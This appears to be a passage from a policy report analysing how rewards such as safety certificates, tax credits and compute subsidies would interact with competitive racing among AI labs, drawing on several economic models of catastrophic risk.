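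In the model, even unlimited data would not let the established company keep the newcomer out. In an example by Jagadeesan and colleagues with settings based on language models, doubling the established company's dataset when it is small doubles the data the newcomer needs. When the dataset is larger, doubling it raises the amount the newcomer needs by about 68 percent, and once it is large enough, doubling it makes no difference.

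The newcomer's advantage shrinks quickly if it has to be nearly as safe as its rival. With the same settings and an established company that has unlimited data, halving the gap between the two companies' safety requirements multiplies the data the newcomer needs by about 8. Once the gap is small, halving it again multiplies the data it needs by 15 or more.

A safety floor that applied equally to all firms could protect established ones. Under a voluntary reward, a newcomer can enter without a certificate, but its AI model will then cost customers more than certified ones. Jagadeesan and colleagues leave prices out of their economic model, so it cannot show which effect is larger. They also assume that safety and performance conflict, and entry is easier in their analysis only because the newcomer is allowed to be less safe. A government that wants both more competitors and safer AI models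 may have to pay for some of the newcomer's safety work.

### Free models and foreign developers

Developers that give away their models' weights (the numbers a model learns in training) gain little from a reward paid through sales, because they sell nothing. If running a free model costs a fifth as much as a certified service, a 10 percent credit on the service will win back few customers.

A research credit could still reach such a developer if the developer paid American tax or the credit were refundable. The government could also offer the purchase credit to companies that host free models for paying customers. Hosts would then have a reason to choose safer models or add safeguards, and developers who wanted hosts to adopt their models would have some reason to help. But the credit would not influence people who run the model themselves, and they can retrain it to remove its safeguards.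 The developer cannot recall their copies, so revoking its certificate after an accident would not stop them from using the model.

A country's reward may have little influence on foreign developers that sell mostly elsewhere. Suppose a developer has $5 billion in annual sales, with 2 percent of them in the United States. A 10 percent credit would allow it to raise its American prices by 11 percent, bringing in an extra $11 million a year. A developer with the same total sales but 80 percent of them in the United States would gain about $440 million. The first developer could reasonably ignore the American certificate, even though a disaster caused by its model could still reach the United States.

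If several large countries accepted the same certificate, more of the foreign developer's sales would depend on it. The countries would have to agree on what counts as safe, and each would have to resist making the test easier for its own companies.

### Money for safety can pay for speed

Firms that earn a reward may also be racing each other, and they can use money they save on safety to move faster. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms competing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that can do a wide range of intellectual work at least as well as people. Each firm divides limited resources between speed, which improves its chance of being first, and safety, which makes a catastrophe less likely but delays AGI.

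In the model described in the first section, firms shift resources from safety to speed as more of them join the race, so AGI arrives sooner and is more dangerous. Once the number of firms passes a critical level, the expected value to a firm of achieving AGI goes from positive to negative, but firms race anyway. Dziuda, quoted by UChicago Harris (2026), explains that a catastrophe would hurt a firm whether or not it had taken part, so it may as well try to win. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches a similar result with a model of investment timing and calls these conditions the "suicide region".

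Giving every firm more resources always makes AGI arrive sooner. If there are few firms, it can also make AGI safer, because they can spend more on safety as well as speed. Above a critical number of firms, extra resources make AGI more dangerous.

A subsidy's effects therefore depend on how much of it ends up funding speed. Suppose a lab has $100 million and, without a subsidy, would spend $80 million on speed and $20 million on safety.

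| | Spending on speed | Spending on safety |
|---|---|---|
| No subsidy | $80 million | $20 million |
| 25% credit, and the lab keeps its own contribution to safety at $20 million | $80 million | $26.7 million |
| The same $6.7 million with no conditions, divided as before | $85.3 million | $21.3 million |
| 25% credit, and the lab does no extra safety work | $85 million | $20 million |

In the second row, all of the subsidy pays for safety. In the last row, the government spends $5 million on safety research, but the result is $5 million more spending on speed. Above the critical number of firms, that would make AGI more dangerous as well as bringing it sooner. A credit only on increases in safety spending would avoid the outcome in the last row.

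It is unclear whether the real industry is above or below the critical number, so a government could not safely assume that extra money would help.

### Does it matter how many firms are racing?

In this model, a certificate that drove small developers out of the race could make AGI safer, even though customers would have less choice. *Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (Polborn, 2025), an earlier model by one of the same economists, suggests the opposite when there are few competitors. In that model, each player decides how tightly to restrict its technology. Looser restrictions make the technology more powerful but may cross an unknown threshold and cause a catastrophe.

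Adding players does not add separate dangers, because only the most reckless player determines the risk, but it makes a small advantage less likely to decide who wins. With *N* players, the gain from slightly looser restrictions is proportional to *(N − 1)/N²*, which is 0.25 for two players, 0.22 for three and 0.16 for five. A single developer is the most careful, and recklessness peaks at two players if the prize is small compared with the harm from a catastrophe.

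Going from four serious labs to two would therefore lower the danger in the newer model and raise it in the older one. Which model is more realistic depends partly on whether each lab adds its own risk. That seems likely for frontier labs, which train different AI systems and could each lose control of one. Gan treats the risks as separate and finds that two racing labs are safer than three, with a 53 percent chance of catastrophe in the main scenario compared with 75 percent.

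Competition may help prevent ordinary accidents. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* argues that fierce competition should lead firms to invest heavily in preventing many kinds of accident, because safety is often part of a product's quality, while neglecting research on catastrophic risks. A certificate that left customers with two suppliers could weaken the pressure to prevent ordinary accidents.

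### Labs that race faster when safety improves

More safety spending can encourage labs to go faster, because they have less to fear. In Gan's main scenario, three labs each devote 50 percent of their computing power to making models more capable and 5 percent to safety. If a rule raised the safety share to 25 percent, the labs would raise the capability share to 75 percent, and the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75 to 53.6 percent. If the labs also agreed on the capability share that was best for them as a group, the chance would fall to 4.1 percent.

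Something similar happens if safety research becomes more productive. With a 25 percent improvement, the chance of catastrophe would fall to 63 percent if labs kept their old pace. Instead they speed up, which cancels about a quarter of the safety gain and leaves the chance at 66 percent.

These figures come from an illustrative scenario, not from measurements of real labs. Gan assumes that labs care only about what they will be worth at the end of the race, which matters especially for revenue ties. Because income from customers along the way has no value to these labs, they can put 25 percent of their computing power into safety and 75 percent into research, leaving none for customers. Real labs need revenue, and a reward on sales would make it more profitable for them to use chips for customers. That could draw some chips away from research, at least until the extra income paid for more.

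Gan also finds that if all labs published their capability findings immediately, none could get ahead, and they would slow to the pace that was best for them as a group. Real releases come later than that, leave out private research and help foreign rivals. The credit proposed by Americans for Responsible Innovation requires labs to publish safety findings but not capability findings, so it would not remove the advantage of being ahead on capability.

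### Cheaper computing and help for one lab

Some rewards make computing cheaper, as the general research credit does for rented computers. Jensen and colleagues model firms that buy computing power and divide it between performance and safety. Better performance makes a system harder to keep safe. If a firm multiplies both uses of computing by *c*, its odds of avoiding a disaster change by a factor of

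*c^(α − θβ)*.

Here *α* measures how quickly safety improves with computing power, *β* measures how quickly performance does, and *θ* is the percentage by which safety falls when performance rises by 1 percent. Suppose *α* and *β* are both 0.5 and a firm doubles its computing power. Its odds of avoiding a disaster improve by 19 percent if *θ* is 0.5, stay the same if *θ* is 1, and worsen by 16 percent if *θ* is 1.5. When firms are identical, cheaper computing makes the industry safer only if *θ* is below *α/β*, because the safety gained from more computing power then exceeds the safety lost to higher performance.

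Helping only one firm can backfire, because its rival may cut corners to keep up. A very large subsidy avoids this, since the rival effectively cannot compete and the favoured firm can be careful without falling behind. Jensen and colleagues found that the government could then make the chance of disaster as low as it wanted, but it would have to pick the winner and accept a near-monopoly.

Some experimental evidence suggests that competitors respond like the rival in this model. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports that people playing a race game were more likely to choose unsafe development when they were behind. They also responded to what their opponent had done in the previous round. A game is much simpler than running a company, but the result suggests that if a reward puts one lab ahead, the others could become less careful.

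In the model by Jensen and colleagues, subsidizing the firm that worries less about a disaster is often safer than subsidizing its more worried rival. The subsidized firm gains a lead and can relax a little, while its rival does not give up much safety to catch up. However, the paper's results come from solving many numerical examples rather than from proof, and this one depends heavily on the numbers chosen.

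The subsidies in the model cut the price of computing, whatever the firm uses it for. *Compute pricing and the AI safety tax*, Jensen's own summary of the work, concludes that changing prices alone does not look especially promising. Jensen thinks a discount for firms that pass a safety audit is "probably much better", though the model does not test one. Such a discount would tie a firm's revenue to its safety work, and a firm that skimped on safety to gain speed would risk losing the discount.

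### Rewards and penalties in a race

*Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2021) compares rewards with penalties. In its model, developers can work safely or save time and money by skipping safety precautions. The first to finish wins a large prize, but an unsafe winner may suffer a disaster and lose everything. Over time, developers copy whichever approach earns more.

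If unsafe development is 1.5 times as fast as safe development, developers learn to be safe without any incentive when the risk of disaster is above 78 percent. When the risk is below 33 percent, they do better on average if they are all unsafe. Between 33 and 78 percent, they would earn more if everyone were safe, but they drift into unsafe development because it wins races.

Safe developers can penalize unsafe rivals, for example by reporting them or refusing to work with them, which slows the rivals down. They can also reward other safe developers by sharing knowledge or staff, which speeds them up. Either action also slows the developer that takes it. In the middle range of risk, penalties usually reduce unsafe development at least as much as rewards do. Rewards work better only when incentives greatly slow the developer that provides them but have an even larger effect on the other developer.

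When the risk is low, strong penalties can stop unsafe development that would have been worth the risk, while rewards do not. Han and colleagues conclude that rewards are the safer choice when nobody knows how dangerous a technology is, and that penalties may work better when the danger is clearly high.

That conclusion depends on who suffers from a disaster. In the model, only the developer that took the risk loses anything. Suppose a disaster also costs the public ten times what a safe developer earns. If unsafe development is again 1.5 times as fast, it would be worth the risk only if the chance of disaster was below about 4 percent, instead of 33 percent. Strict penalties would then be much less likely to go too far. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* likewise finds that well-designed private liability can deter unsafe deployment, even when the possible disaster is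 existential.

The incentives in Han and colleagues' model also come from competitors, not a government, and they change a developer's speed rather than its revenue. The policy closest to the model's reward is priority treatment for safe labs, such as the faster security clearances Arbel proposes, and the results are less relevant to cash incentives.

### When the reward is too small to matter

Even a well-designed reward has to be large enough for a firm to notice. The table compares a 25 percent credit with the revenue of a hypothetical frontier firm that takes in $15 billion a quarter.

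| Safety spending per year | Credit per quarter | Share of quarterly revenue | Time the firm takes to earn as much from sales |
|---|---|---|---|
| $50 million | $3.1 million | 0.02% | 27 minutes |
| $200 million | $12.5 million | 0.08% | Just under 2 hours |
| $1 billion | $62.5 million | 0.4% | 9 hours |
| $5 billion | $313 million | 2.1% | Almost 2 days |

Even a credit this small can change which research projects a firm chooses, but it is too small to persuade a firm to give up sales to be safer.

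Suppose the firm has a new model that would raise its sales by 10 percent, and it keeps 40 cents of each extra dollar as profit. Holding the model back for a month of further tests would cost it $200 million in profit. If the tests cost $10 million, the credit would be worth $2.5 million. The firm would run the tests if they didn't delay the release, but the credit would almost never persuade it to wait.

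A 10 percent credit for buyers is large enough to affect such a decision. The firm would accept the delay if it needed the tests to keep its certificate and losing the certificate would reduce its profit by more than $200 million. If all of the firm's sales qualified, the government would pay about $6 billion a year to influence decisions like this one.

Slowing the whole race would take even more. In Gan's main scenario, finishing a month earlier raises a lab's expected winnings by about 2.75 percent, before counting the added danger. If a government paid the three labs to spend about 28 months instead of 18 on the most dangerous stage of development, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75 to 53 percent. At that pace, another month's delay would reduce the danger enough to be worth about 1.7 percent to each lab, so the payment would have to cover the remaining 1.1 percent.

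If each lab expected to win something worth $500 billion, the payment would be more than $5 billion per lab for each month of delay, far more than any credit in the table. A binding limit on every lab's research could slow it just as much without any payment, and in Gan's model all three labs would be better off under that limit.
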